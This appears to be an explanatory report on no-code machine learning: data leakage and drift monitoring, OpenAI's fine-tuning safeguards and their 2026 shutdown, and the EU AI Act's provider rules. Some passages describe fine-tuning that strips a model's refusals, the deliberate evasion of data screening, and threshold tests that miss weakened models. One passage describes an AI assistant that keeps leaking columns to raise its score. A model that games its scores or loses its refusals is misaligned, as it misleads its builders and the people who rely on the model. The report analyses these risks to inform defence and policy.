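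One Model acknowledges that its check can drop legitimate columns or miss leaking ones, but says this is quite rare. Users can protect columns from removal, but they need to know why a column predicts so well to use this option properly.

These checks also miss patient overlap between the training and test sets. Suppose a hospital's table has five visits per patient, and someone has deleted the patient numbers for privacy. Age, height and postcode may each predict the disease poorly, so every column passes. Together they can identify the patient, so a random split still leaks information when one patient's visits land in both sets. A group split prevents this by keeping each patient's visits in the same set, and the Leicester papilledema team chose its platforms because they offer it. But a group split needs the patient numbers, which were deleted here.

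### Drift after release

Companies that sell monitoring use "drift" for a distribution shift that appears after release. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The software divides a column's values into bins and compares each bin's share of the training data (e, for expected) with its share of recent data (a, for actual):

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

Suppose half of the jacket retailer's customers were under 30 in the training data, and 70% are now. The calculation is

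(0.7 − 0.5) ln(0.7/0.5) + (0.3 − 0.5) ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.067 + 0.102 ≈ 0.17

Whether this triggers a warning depends on the platform. DataRobot's *Data drift* gives a default threshold of 0.15, so DataRobot would flag the column. According to DataRobot's *Set up data drift monitoring*, it would by default mark the whole deployment as "Failing" if the column is important to the model, and "At Risk" if not. Qlik, which also has a no-code prediction tool, classes a PSI between 0.1 and 0.25 as minor and suggests retraining at 0.25 or above.

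Google Cloud would not send an alert with its default settings. For a column of categories, such as age groups, it measures the largest change in any category's share, according to *ThresholdConfig*. That change is 0.2 here, and the default threshold is 0.3, according to *Introduction to Model Monitoring*. Google Cloud would send an alert only once more than 80% of customers were under 30, when the PSI would be above 0.41.

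A small business may get false alarms instead. Even if nothing has changed, random variation produces an average PSI of roughly (B − 1)/n, where B is the number of bins and n is the number of recent rows, provided the training set is much larger. With ten bins and 50 recent customers, the average is 9/50, or 0.18, which is above DataRobot's threshold.

A more serious limitation is that drift checks compare only inputs, so they can't detect a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. Suppose 80% of the retailer's customers under 30 buy a jacket and 20% of the others do, so the model predicts "yes" for everyone under 30 and "no" for everyone else. It is right 80% of the time. Then fashions change, and 40% of the younger customers buy a jacket, compared with 60% of the others. The model is now right only 40% of the time, but if the mix of ages stays the same, a drift check on age won't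 detect the problem.

| Situation | Customers under 30 | PSI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 50% | 0 | 80% |
| More young customers, same tastes | 70% | 0.17 | 80% |
| Same customers, new tastes | 50% | 0 | 40% |

The population stability index (PSI) triggers an alert for a harmless change but stays at zero when the model's accuracy halves. Monitoring the predictions doesn't reveal the drop either, because the model still predicts "yes" for half the customers.

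The retailer can discover the change only by comparing predictions with real purchases. Azure offers this comparison, but Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* says it requires the actual outcomes. If the model predicts purchases over the next year, the full results take a year to arrive. A clinic may wait even longer to learn which patients had a stroke, and may never find out about patients who move away.

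Monitoring is cheap for small datasets. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform pricing* lists $3.50 per gigabyte analysed, including the training data, so setting up monitoring for a 10-megabyte table would cost about four cents. A newer version is free during its preview, apart from charges for the other Google services it uses. DataRobot marks only the monitoring of location data as a premium feature. Azure runs monitoring as separate computing jobs, which presumably add to the bill.

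Setting up the monitoring is probably a bigger obstacle than paying for it. Microsoft recommends choosing the measures and thresholds with data scientists who know the model, but many no-code builders have no data scientists to work with. DataRobot automatically starts tracking up to 25 columns, but someone still has to open the dashboard or set up the emails, then decide whether a red mark means the model needs retraining.

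### Evidence that the checks work

Researchers do not seem to have published a test where they uploaded tables with planted faults to the main commercial platforms and counted the faults each one caught. The altered stroke table would suit this test because it contains both an obvious leak and a subtle one. Until someone runs such a test, calculations like the one for the BMI column are the best available guide to what the thresholds would catch.

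Researchers have tested tools that look for leakage in code. Alturayeif and Hassine (2025), in *Data leakage detection in machine learning code*, report that the program by Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues was 92.9% accurate and found leakage in about 30% of the public notebooks it checked. Another program they describe found 30 real leaks in 2,088 notebooks. About 94% of its warnings were correct, but that figure does not measure how many leaks it missed. The large gap between these results suggests that the programs looked for different things or missed different proportions of the leaks.

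Alturayeif and Hassine trained their own models to recognise leaky code. The best achieved an F2 score of 0.72. This score combines precision P and recall R, with more weight on recall:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

For example, a tool that found 81% of the leaks but was right in only half of its warnings would score 0.72. Such a tool could be useful to a programmer who checks every warning, but it would not be reliable enough to certify a project as free of leakage.

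These results don't transfer directly to no-code tools. The programs check for mistakes in procedure, such as rescaling the data before separating the test set, or choosing a model by its test score. A no-code platform can prevent many of these mistakes by fixing the order of the steps. Alturayeif and Hassine note that this could prevent some leakage, but that nobody had yet measured how well it works.

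DataRobot's older interface, DataRobot Classic, hides the score on the final holdout set behind a padlock icon until the builder has chosen a model. This is sensible because it doesn't rely on the builder understanding why looking early is a problem.

A platform controls only what happens to data after the upload. Google suggests adding a column for how often each customer has bought in the past, and warns that new columns can leak the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Suppose a builder calculates this column in a spreadsheet by averaging all of a customer's rows, including the purchase to be predicted. If the customer has only one row, the average equals the outcome. The software can then split the data correctly and still report a score that is too high.

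Reading the code also cannot show what a column means. *LeakageDetector* gives the example of predicting someone's yearly salary from a table that includes their monthly salary. The code may be correct, but the model can get the answer by multiplying the monthly salary by 12. DataRobot's check would catch this column easily. *LeakageDetector* states that the tool's suggested fixes are no substitute for human judgement. Its test had only eight participants and did not measure the tool's accuracy separately.

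### AI assistants in place of an expert

An AI assistant has an advantage over a statistical check such as a Gini score because it can use general knowledge to interpret column names. It has a good chance of recognising the survival column in the stroke table as a leak. It could also ask the ice cream seller whether the temperatures are forecasts or measurements.

Companies are adding assistants to their data tools. Google Cloud advertises a Data Science Agent that explores data and produces charts in Colab notebooks. It is unclear how often such assistants catch or cause leakage.

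Alturayeif and Hassine also prompted a language model to find leakage in code, and it did worse than their best trained model. They published this result in March 2025, and language models have improved so much since then that the comparison is a poor guide to current ones.

An assistant could also make leakage worse. If a builder asks for the highest score, an assistant that tries different columns and keeps whatever raises the score will tend to keep a leaking one. Assistants can also try far more models than a person would. Suppose one tests 100 models on the same 50 images, and none does better than chance. Their scores will average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 7 points, but the best will typically score about 68%. A holdout set would expose the inflated score, provided the assistant cannot use that set while choosing a model.

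Some of the necessary facts are not in the data, such as when nurses weighed the stroke patients or which anonymous X-rays belong to the same person. A good assistant would therefore ask the builder when each value is recorded, whether it will be available at prediction time, and whether any patient, customer or machine appears more than once. A nurse or shopkeeper can often answer these questions without knowing what data leakage is.

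## OpenAI's fine-tuning service and its safeguards, 2023 to 2027

OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which a beginner can use through a web page, screens the builder's data, tests whether the trained model still refuses harmful requests, and blocks the model if it fails. Most other no-code fine-tuning tools don't appear to run such a test. OpenAI is closing the service. Customers can't start new training jobs after mid-December 2026, and most or all of the remaining fine-tuned models will stop working in January 2027.

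### From launch to closure

OpenAI opened the service for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. In an example from its announcement, training on a 100,000-token file for three passes would cost $2.40. By April 2024, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). One was the job site Indeed, which sends people personalised explanations of why a job might suit them. Fine-tuning let Indeed shorten its prompts by 80%, and it went from sending fewer than a million messages a month to about 20 million. At the time, OpenAI predicted that most organisations would eventually have customised models.

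Two years later, OpenAI began to shut the service down. The dates below, except the December one, come from OpenAI's list of retired products and an earlier version of it, OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to stop new training on 6 January 2027 but moved to an earlier date.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
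| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model for 60 days can no longer train one |
| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano stop working |
| 15 December 2026 | Remaining customers can no longer start training jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini stop working |

A model trained just before the December cutoff will last about a month, unless OpenAI agrees to sell the customer dedicated capacity to keep it running. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a widely available model. This time it gave three months' notice and didn't explain why, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). The recommended replacement for all four models is GPT-6 Luna, which customers can't fine-tune. A shop whose chatbot runs on a fine-tuned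 GPT-4.1 mini has to rebuild it over Christmas, and any tests of the old chatbot won't apply to the new one.

OpenAI told developers by email that it was closing the service because newer models are much better at following instructions and formats. Prompting had become cheaper and faster, it wrote, so it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning" (Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). The passages Sawers quotes do not mention safety. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one user speculated that OpenAI was short of computing power.

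### What each safeguard catches

OpenAI's usage policies prohibit customers from using its models for purposes such as fraud and malware. The policies may deter someone who hasn't realised that a project is forbidden. They do little to help a well-meaning novice whose project is allowed but whose model has stopped refusing some harmful requests, because the novice has no reason to think anything is wrong. In practice, the policies mainly give OpenAI grounds for the other three safeguards.

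The second safeguard is a check of the uploaded data. From the start, OpenAI screened training files with its Moderation API, which flags harmful text, and a second system based on GPT-4. It said this was to preserve the original model's safety features. A novice who uploads years of customer emails without reading them may include threats, sexual messages or racist abuse, and this check could stop the model from learning to imitate them.

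Harmless rows of training data can also weaken a model's refusals, as Qi and colleagues found with OpenAI's service in 2023, and screening for harmful rows will let them through. Screening also has no obvious way to recognise a clinic's outdated advice, because the advice is polite and was once correct. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) showed on OpenAI's service that users can also evade screening on purpose.

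Screening can also reject data that seem harmless to the builder. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a user of OpenAI's forum reports that the service refused to train GPT-4.1 mini on a file because it had "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies". The user had already run every row through OpenAI's public moderation tool at a very strict setting, which flagged nothing, and had trained GPT-3.5 on the same file without trouble. The user may have been wrong about the data, but the error message did not identify the offending rows, which gives a beginner little help in fixing the file. The check might also block some legitimate projects. For example, someone who wants a model to recognise abusive posts on an online forum has to upload examples of them.

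OpenAI's third safeguard, a test of the finished model, is the one that can catch weakened refusals. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company assesses each trained model in 13 categories, including hate, violence, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many of the model's answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the builder which categories it failed. The test can catch weakened refusals whatever caused them, even if the training data covered only something harmless like delivery times.

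The test compares the model with a fixed threshold, so it can still miss a large change. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the thresholds or the number of test requests. If OpenAI sent 100 harmful requests in a category and blocked any model that answered more than ten, a model that answers 20% of such requests would pass less than 1% of the time. One that answers 8% would pass about 82% of the time, even if it had answered only 1% before fine-tuning. A builder who saw only that the model had passed would not know that harmful answers had become eight times as common.

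A general test also can't cover everything a particular chatbot might do. The GPT-4o-mini model that gave Fraser and colleagues abusive answers was fine-tuned through this service. Dubiński and colleagues' models misbehaved mainly when a question resembled the faulty training rows, and a standard set of requests is unlikely to include such questions. The 13 categories concern harmful content, so a model could pass the test in every category while giving patients an outdated vaccination schedule.

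The safety test has also sometimes been unreliable. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a forum user describes training GPT-4.1 mini on a dataset that had previously produced an acceptable model. The new model failed, even with the same data, settings and random seed. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again, which suggests that the fault was in the service rather than the data. A novice could have spent days searching the dataset for the cause.

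OpenAI advises customers to run their own tests too, and to set them up before training. It used to offer a dashboard for this, called Evals, but made it read-only at the end of October 2026 and planned to close it a month later. It directs users to Promptfoo, a separate testing tool.

The fourth safeguard applies after release. When it launched fine-tuning for GPT-4o, OpenAI said that it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them (OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) gives no further detail). OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains the procedure for GPT-5 and later models:

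1. OpenAI sorts requests by risk.
2. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning.
3. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model.

The models that customers can fine-tune are older than GPT-5, so OpenAI's procedure for them may differ. A similar warning would help a novice whose customers misuse a chatbot, because it might be the novice's first sign of the misuse. OpenAI can also block one user instead of the whole organisation, but only if the builder attaches an anonymous identifier to each person's requests. The identifier is optional, and a beginner could easily leave it out and lose access because of one customer. At present OpenAI blocks individual users only for suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, so these blocks would not protect a shop's customers from insults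 or bad advice.

### Hosted services that are still open

Microsoft fine-tunes some of the same OpenAI models on its Foundry platform, with similar safeguards. It introduced automated checks of the training data and the finished model in May 2024, according to the company's blog (AliciaFrame, 2024). The table compares OpenAI's safeguards with those in Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Both companies have terms of use as well.

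| Safeguard | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of data | Rejects files with too many rows that break its policies | Rejects files with harmful content above a set severity, and names the categories |
| Test of the finished model | 13 categories; blocks models that fail | Four categories, in simulated conversations; blocks models that fail |
| After release | Safety tests, monitoring, warnings and loss of access | Content filters, which customers can configure |

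Microsoft's four categories are violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. A model that started helping with fraud would not clearly fall under any of them, while OpenAI has a category for illegal acts. Microsoft's error messages are more useful to a beginner because they name the type of harm found in the data as well as in the model. Customers can't change the thresholds, and they don't pay for a run if the model fails.

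Microsoft is keeping its service open for longer. In davevoutila's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), a post on its blog, Microsoft promises to run fine-tuned versions of both models until 31 March 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 will run for a year after Microsoft stops training them. But to qualify for the extra training time, new customers had to start fine-tuning GPT-4o by 31 March 2026. That was five weeks before OpenAI announced the closure of its own service, so anyone who turned to Microsoft after OpenAI shut them out in May had already missed the deadline.

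Microsoft also fine-tunes open-weight models on Foundry. The property company CoStar, for example, uses a small Ministral model to run searches on Homes.com. It isn't clear whether Microsoft tests these models in the same way. That matters because another Ministral model had the worst score in Domingues and colleagues' study of emergent misalignment.

Amazon's service comes closest to being suitable for beginners. AWS's *New serverless customization in Amazon SageMaker AI accelerates model fine-tuning* (2025) describes fine-tuning Amazon's own Nova models and four open-weight families, including Llama and Qwen, in a few clicks. The software chooses the computing hardware automatically. Sawers wrote in May 2026 that businesses could also fine-tune Gemini through Google and Claude through Amazon. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines makes its Tinker AI fine-tuning service generally available*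 (2025) reports that Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, opened Tinker to everyone in December 2025.

It is unclear how far these three companies screen data or test finished models, so a builder who moves to one of them from OpenAI should not assume that a model has passed a safety test just because the platform allows its deployment. Comparing the model's refusals before and after fine-tuning would still be worthwhile, and it doesn't require access to the weights.

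### Where small builders might go

OpenAI expects most former fine-tuning customers to use prompts instead. A prompt can contain instructions and a few sample answers, and software can look up relevant documents and add them to it, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Sawers quotes two people who believe this shift has already happened. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant, considers fine-tuning too expensive, risky and slow compared with giving a strong model the right information and tools. Laurie Voss, of the AI-monitoring company Arize, thinks a few specialist firms are training models more than ever while everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests around them. Both work in the industry that builds these systems, and neither gives figures in the article.

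The costs do favour prompting for a small builder. OpenAI's *Model optimization* lists shorter prompts among the benefits of fine-tuning, but they save little money at low volume. If a shop handled 10,000 messages a month and fine-tuning cut each prompt from 2,000 tokens to 400, the same 80% reduction that Indeed achieved, it would save 16 million tokens a month. At $1.50 per million tokens, the price Google will charge for Gemini 3.8 Flash input from January, that is $24. With Indeed's 20 million messages, the saving would be $48,000. Both savings would be smaller if the fine-tuned model cost more per token.

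Prompting is also safer because it doesn't change the weights, so the model keeps all the safety training its developer gave it. If the shop makes a mistake in a prompt, it can correct the text in a minute, whereas a mistake in the training data may require another training run. But a prompt can still contain wrong information. A clinic that lets a chatbot look up its 100 outdated answers will still send some of them to patients.

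Ready-made agents are another option, but they can be withdrawn too. OpenAI scheduled Agent Builder, its tool for assembling agents, to close on 30 November 2026. It suggests switching to either a kit for programmers or ChatGPT Workspace Agents, the more likely choice for someone who doesn't write code.

Some customers say prompting isn't enough for them. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one person creates characters with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 because prompts and retrieved documents don't produce a consistent personality. Another wants accurate answers for a particular profession. Customers like these have the strongest reason to try an open-weight model. Switching carries some risk for the character creator, because the role-play model in Behrouzi and colleagues' tests answered more jailbreak prompts than the original model.

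A builder who trains an open-weight model at home with a program such as Unsloth Studio loses three of OpenAI's four safeguards. The model's licence may still prohibit some uses, but no company screens the data, tests the result or monitors the chatbot afterwards. The repairs that researchers have developed for open models could make up for some of this, if the builder knew about them. OpenAI's safeguards may also drive people away to programs that have no such checks. After a discussion of unexplained rejections in *Fine-tuning blocked*, one user called the safety blocks "awful" and complained that a dataset accepted one month could fail the next.

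Whether the closure makes fine-tuned chatbots less safe overall depends on how many builders take each route. Let h be the share of models from the hosted service that are unsafe despite its tests, o the share of home-made open-weight models that are unsafe, and q the share of former customers who switch to open-weight models. Assume that everyone else turns to prompting and that none of their chatbots is unsafe, which is generous. The closure then increases the number of unsafe chatbots if

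q × o > h

For example, if 2% of the hosted models and 20% of the open-weight ones are unsafe, the closure does harm once more than 10% of customers switch to open-weight models. If the hosted tests work poorly and 10% of the hosted models are unsafe, that threshold rises to 50%. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, argued in a policy brief on Qi and colleagues' work that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, which would mean that the share of unsafe models is not much smaller among hosted models than among open-weight ones. OpenAI has since added its published test of finished models to the screening it had in 2023, so the gap may have widened.

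Nobody seems to have measured any of the three numbers. OpenAI's remark about fewer uses for fine-tuning is the best evidence that q is small, but the company gave no data and was explaining an unpopular decision. The forum posts show that some people want to keep fine-tuning, but not how many. Han and Takahashi counted derivatives on Hugging Face in January 2026, before the closure began, so a second count in 2027 could reveal an unusual rise. It would miss models kept on people's own computers, where a small business would probably run a chatbot trained on its customers' emails.

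## The EU AI Act and people who adapt a model

Most duties in the EU AI Act fall on providers. A provider develops an AI model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Deployers, who use a system professionally, have lighter duties. Someone who adapts another company's model can become a provider in two ways: by modifying a general-purpose model with a large amount of computing power, or by changing a system's purpose to one the Act classes as high-risk. Neither test considers whether the model still refuses harmful requests, so a builder can weaken a model's refusals without taking on a provider's duties.

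### The compute test

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. That includes most of the larger chat models a beginner might fine-tune, but not a classifier for broken bones.

The Act mentions that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but it doesn't specify when the person who did the fine-tuning becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), modifiers become providers only if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models). The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third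 of the compute used to train the original model.

These guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the European Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its *General FAQ* gives the same one-third figure, which the 2026 amendments to the Act did not change.

A common estimate of training compute is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens and later fine-tuned on 15 million, the estimates are:

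Original training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

Fine-tuning: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10⁶) = 7.2 × 10¹⁷

The fine-tuning uses a millionth of the original compute, and a LoRA run of the same length would use even less because LoRA needs less computation per token. To reach the one-third threshold, the builder would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, which would cost $8.5 million at Microsoft's lowest fine-tuning price of $1.70 per million tokens.

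Some builders can't find out or estimate how much compute it took to train the original model. For them, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model has systemic risk. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this replacement threshold is about a seventh of the usual one, but still about 46,000 times the compute of this run.

Guo and colleagues removed most of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals by training it on 100 harmless examples. If each example had 100 tokens, five passes over them totaled 50,000 tokens, one hundred-millionth of the 5 trillion needed to cross the threshold.

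The European Commission chose compute because companies can estimate it fairly easily. It set a relative threshold to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models. It accepts that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

### A clinic manager under Article 25

The rules for high-risk systems apply regardless of how much computing power is used to adapt a model. For example, a clinic manager in the EU might fine-tune a general chat assistant on 2,000 old case notes and use it to rank emergency patients by urgency. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, includes emergency patient triage.

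Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a person or organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system by doing any of these things:

- putting its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently
- substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk
- changing the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

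The manager has done the last of these, so the clinic becomes the provider. It would be a provider under Article 25 even if the manager had written a prompt instead of fine-tuning the model. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of a company that sends CVs to a general chat system with a prompt template and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes a provider because it has changed the system's purpose, even though it hasn't changed the model.

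Article 25 refers to AI systems, so it is less clear how it applies to a manager who starts from downloaded weights rather than a finished chatbot. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that the unclear boundary between a model and a system leaves doubt about who has a provider's duties. That doubt probably makes little difference here, because a clinic that builds a triage system around a downloaded model and puts it into service under its own name is a provider under the ordinary definition. So is a clinic that trains a triage model on its own records with AutoML, even though it has not modified anyone else's system.

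According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines treat such a system as high-risk whether or not a person checks its output, so having a nurse confirm every ranking would not change its classification. The Act exempts some listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as purely preparatory tasks. Software that only puts case notes into a standard format might qualify, but software that decides who is seen first is unlikely to. The provider makes this assessment itself and must document it, and the authorities can overrule it.

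A clinic can also move into high-risk use without anyone deciding to build a triage tool. Its staff might first ask a general assistant to summarise notes, and later ask it which patient sounds most urgent. Schnurr discusses a similar case, in which a personnel department uses an assistant to compare job candidates, and finds it unclear whether the employer becomes a provider.

If the clinic instead buys a purpose-built triage system and uses it as supplied, it is only a deployer. Fine-tuning the system on its own records could make the clinic a provider if that counts as a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Schnurr considers it uncertain whether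 routine retraining on new data of the same kind would count.

Schnurr also describes a distribution shift that the Act may not require anyone to reassess. In the example, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to monitor patients afterwards, with alarm thresholds that depend on the first system's score. The supplier of the risk score recalibrates it on data from newer patients, as its approved plan allows. The alarm system then receives scores unlike those used to validate it, so it may perform worse even though nobody has substantially modified either system.

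### What a high-risk provider must do

The table matches the Act's general duties to faults involving data leakage, group splits and refusals, none of which the Act mentions. The last column is an interpretation of what those duties would mean for the clinic.

| Duty | Fault it could catch | What the clinic would do |
|---|---|---|
| Data (Article 10): relevant, representative data, as free of errors as possible, that suit the setting | Leakage, shift, outdated answers | Keep each patient's notes in one set; check that the notes resemble today's patients |
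| Risk management (Article 9): identify foreseeable risks, including misuse | Lost refusals | Send the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning |
| Testing (Article 9): use metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand | Leakage, if the test data are independent | Decide how many urgent cases the tool may miss before seeing its score |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15): perform well and consistently throughout the system's life | Leakage, shift | Report the accuracy on new patients, including the share of urgent cases found |
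| Monitoring (Article 72): collect and analyse performance data after release | Shift | Compare the rankings with what later happened to the patients |

The Act covers leakage fairly well. It defines testing data as data for an "independent evaluation" of the system, and a test set is hardly independent if it contains other notes from patients in the training data. The Act's monitoring rules also cover distribution shift well, because Article 72 applies to performance as well as inputs.

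The Act is harder to apply to refusals that a model has lost. The clinic has to consider the risks of its triage tool, so it should test how the tool responds if a distressed patient asks about a fatal dose. It is much less clear that the clinic has to test whether the tool would help a stranger write a phishing email. If patients never type into the tool, the clinic could reasonably treat many such requests as irrelevant.

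The duties also depend heavily on the builder's own knowledge. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems currently need assessment by an outside body, so a clinic whose tool is not a medical device would assess its own work. A manager who had never heard of leakage could sign the declaration in good faith based on an inflated score. If the tool is also a medical device, the clinic must follow the assessment procedure for medical devices, which often involves an outside body.

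The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made compliance easier for small firms. They can use a simplified form for the technical documentation, and the required quality management system should be proportionate to their size. The amendment also softened the duty most directly concerned with inexperience. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they must take measures to support their staff's learning and need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

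### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the legislators postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including with fines |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage |
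| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Article 25 follows the high-risk timetable, so the manager's clinic has none of these duties yet. A triage tool that is also a medical device falls under both annexes, and it isn't clear which of the two dates applies.

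Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. If the clinic is private and puts its tool into service in November 2027, it could therefore run the same version indefinitely without the high-risk duties. This could discourage maintenance. If the clinic noticed that its patients had changed and the model was getting worse, it might want to retrain the model, but it would lose the exemption if the authorities treated the retraining as a significant design change.

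### The platform and the supplier of the base model

A no-code platform does not become the provider of the clinic's triage tool just by supplying the software that trained it. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The rule covers suppliers of tools and services, and the 2026 amendment added suppliers of AI models. The clinic could use such an agreement to ask how the platform splits data or whether it tests refusals after fine-tuning, though the Act itself does not require the platform to run that test.

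This rule exempts free, open-source tools, and the exemption appears to cover Unsloth Studio. It does not cover general-purpose models, even those under an open-source licence. Read literally, the rule would require a company that gives away such a model to have a written agreement with every business that builds a high-risk system on it. That seems impractical for a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded, though the Act's AI Office may publish standard terms.

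When somebody turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider also has to cooperate. Since the amendment, this explicitly includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. Suppliers who break either cooperation rule now risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But the original provider doesn't have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The clinic would then have all of a provider's duties and might get little help with them. Schnurr points out that the rule on written agreements has no such opt-out, so it is unclear whether a supplier that opts out would still have to help.

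A company's advertising can make it responsible for high-risk uses of its AI system. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, explains that a company presenting its system as broadly applicable needs to exclude high-risk uses consistently. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the company's own examples promote them. A chatbot company that demonstrated emergency triage on its website could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system.

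The supplier of a general-purpose base model has separate duties to document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The documentation for builders includes intended tasks, acceptable uses and technical requirements, but the European Commission does not list any measurement of how well refusals survive fine-tuning. Open-source suppliers can be exempt from the documentation duties unless their model has systemic risk. Suppliers of models with systemic risk must also test them and reduce the risks they find.

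With a hosted service, it may be unclear who modified the model. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this can depend on who controls the weights, and give fine-tuning through a company's interface as an example. A customer of OpenAI's service never receives the weights, so OpenAI might count as the modifier. Even then, the fine-tuned version would not be a new model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that later training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses.

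### Should small fine-tunes count?

The compute test leaves a gap because a model can lose most of its refusals through a modification that takes very little compute. The Act could support a stricter reading. Before the guidelines came out, *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) took one of the Act's recitals to mean that anyone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model has a provider's duties for the changes. On that reading, the maker of every derivative on the EU market would at least have had to document it. In practice, few of the model cards that Han and Takahashi checked mention safety.

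The objection is that thousands of people would have to do paperwork that fixed very little. If documenting each of the 3,353 known derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B took 20 hours, that one base model would require about 67,000 hours of work, or roughly 40 years of full-time work. Many of those derivatives may be no less safe than the original. The European Commission defends its high threshold on similar grounds, saying it lets most developers build on existing models "without excessive regulatory burden".

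Schnurr raises the same concern about Article 25. If the threshold for changing a system's purpose were low, ordinary businesses could become providers of high-risk systems because their staff used a general assistant for supporting work. The concern is reasonable, though the paper appeared in a series that received support or input from companies with an interest in light regulation, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

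Lowering the compute threshold would not require most small builders to test their models for safety. A builder who crosses the threshold has to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the new training data and publish a summary of that data. Only providers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate safety. A shop that fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model could therefore publish an accurate summary of the delivery questions it trained on, meet every other requirement, and still release a chatbot that no longer refuses harmful requests.

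The EU has just adopted a rule for one kind of harm that depends instead on the model's safeguards. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The amending regulation lists refusal training among the possible safeguards. The ban has no compute threshold, so it could apply to someone who fine-tunes an image generator at home and offers it to the public after it has stopped refusing such requests.

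Extending that approach to other harms would require an agreed test and a decision about who runs it. The test need not cost much. Sending 300 requests to a model before and after fine-tuning produces 600 answers. At 500 tokens each, they total 300,000 tokens, which would cost $3 at $10 per million, plus the cost of judging the answers.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses requiring developers of base models, for example, to restrict fine-tuning that would weaken safeguards or to withdraw access from customers who do it. That could work for a hosted service, where one company can check thousands of customers' models, as OpenAI and Microsoft already do. The developer of an open-weight model has no such control. The maker of the fine-tuning program is better placed to check those models, but a legal duty to do so would fall partly on volunteers who give their software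 away.

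## Who pays when a no-code model does harm

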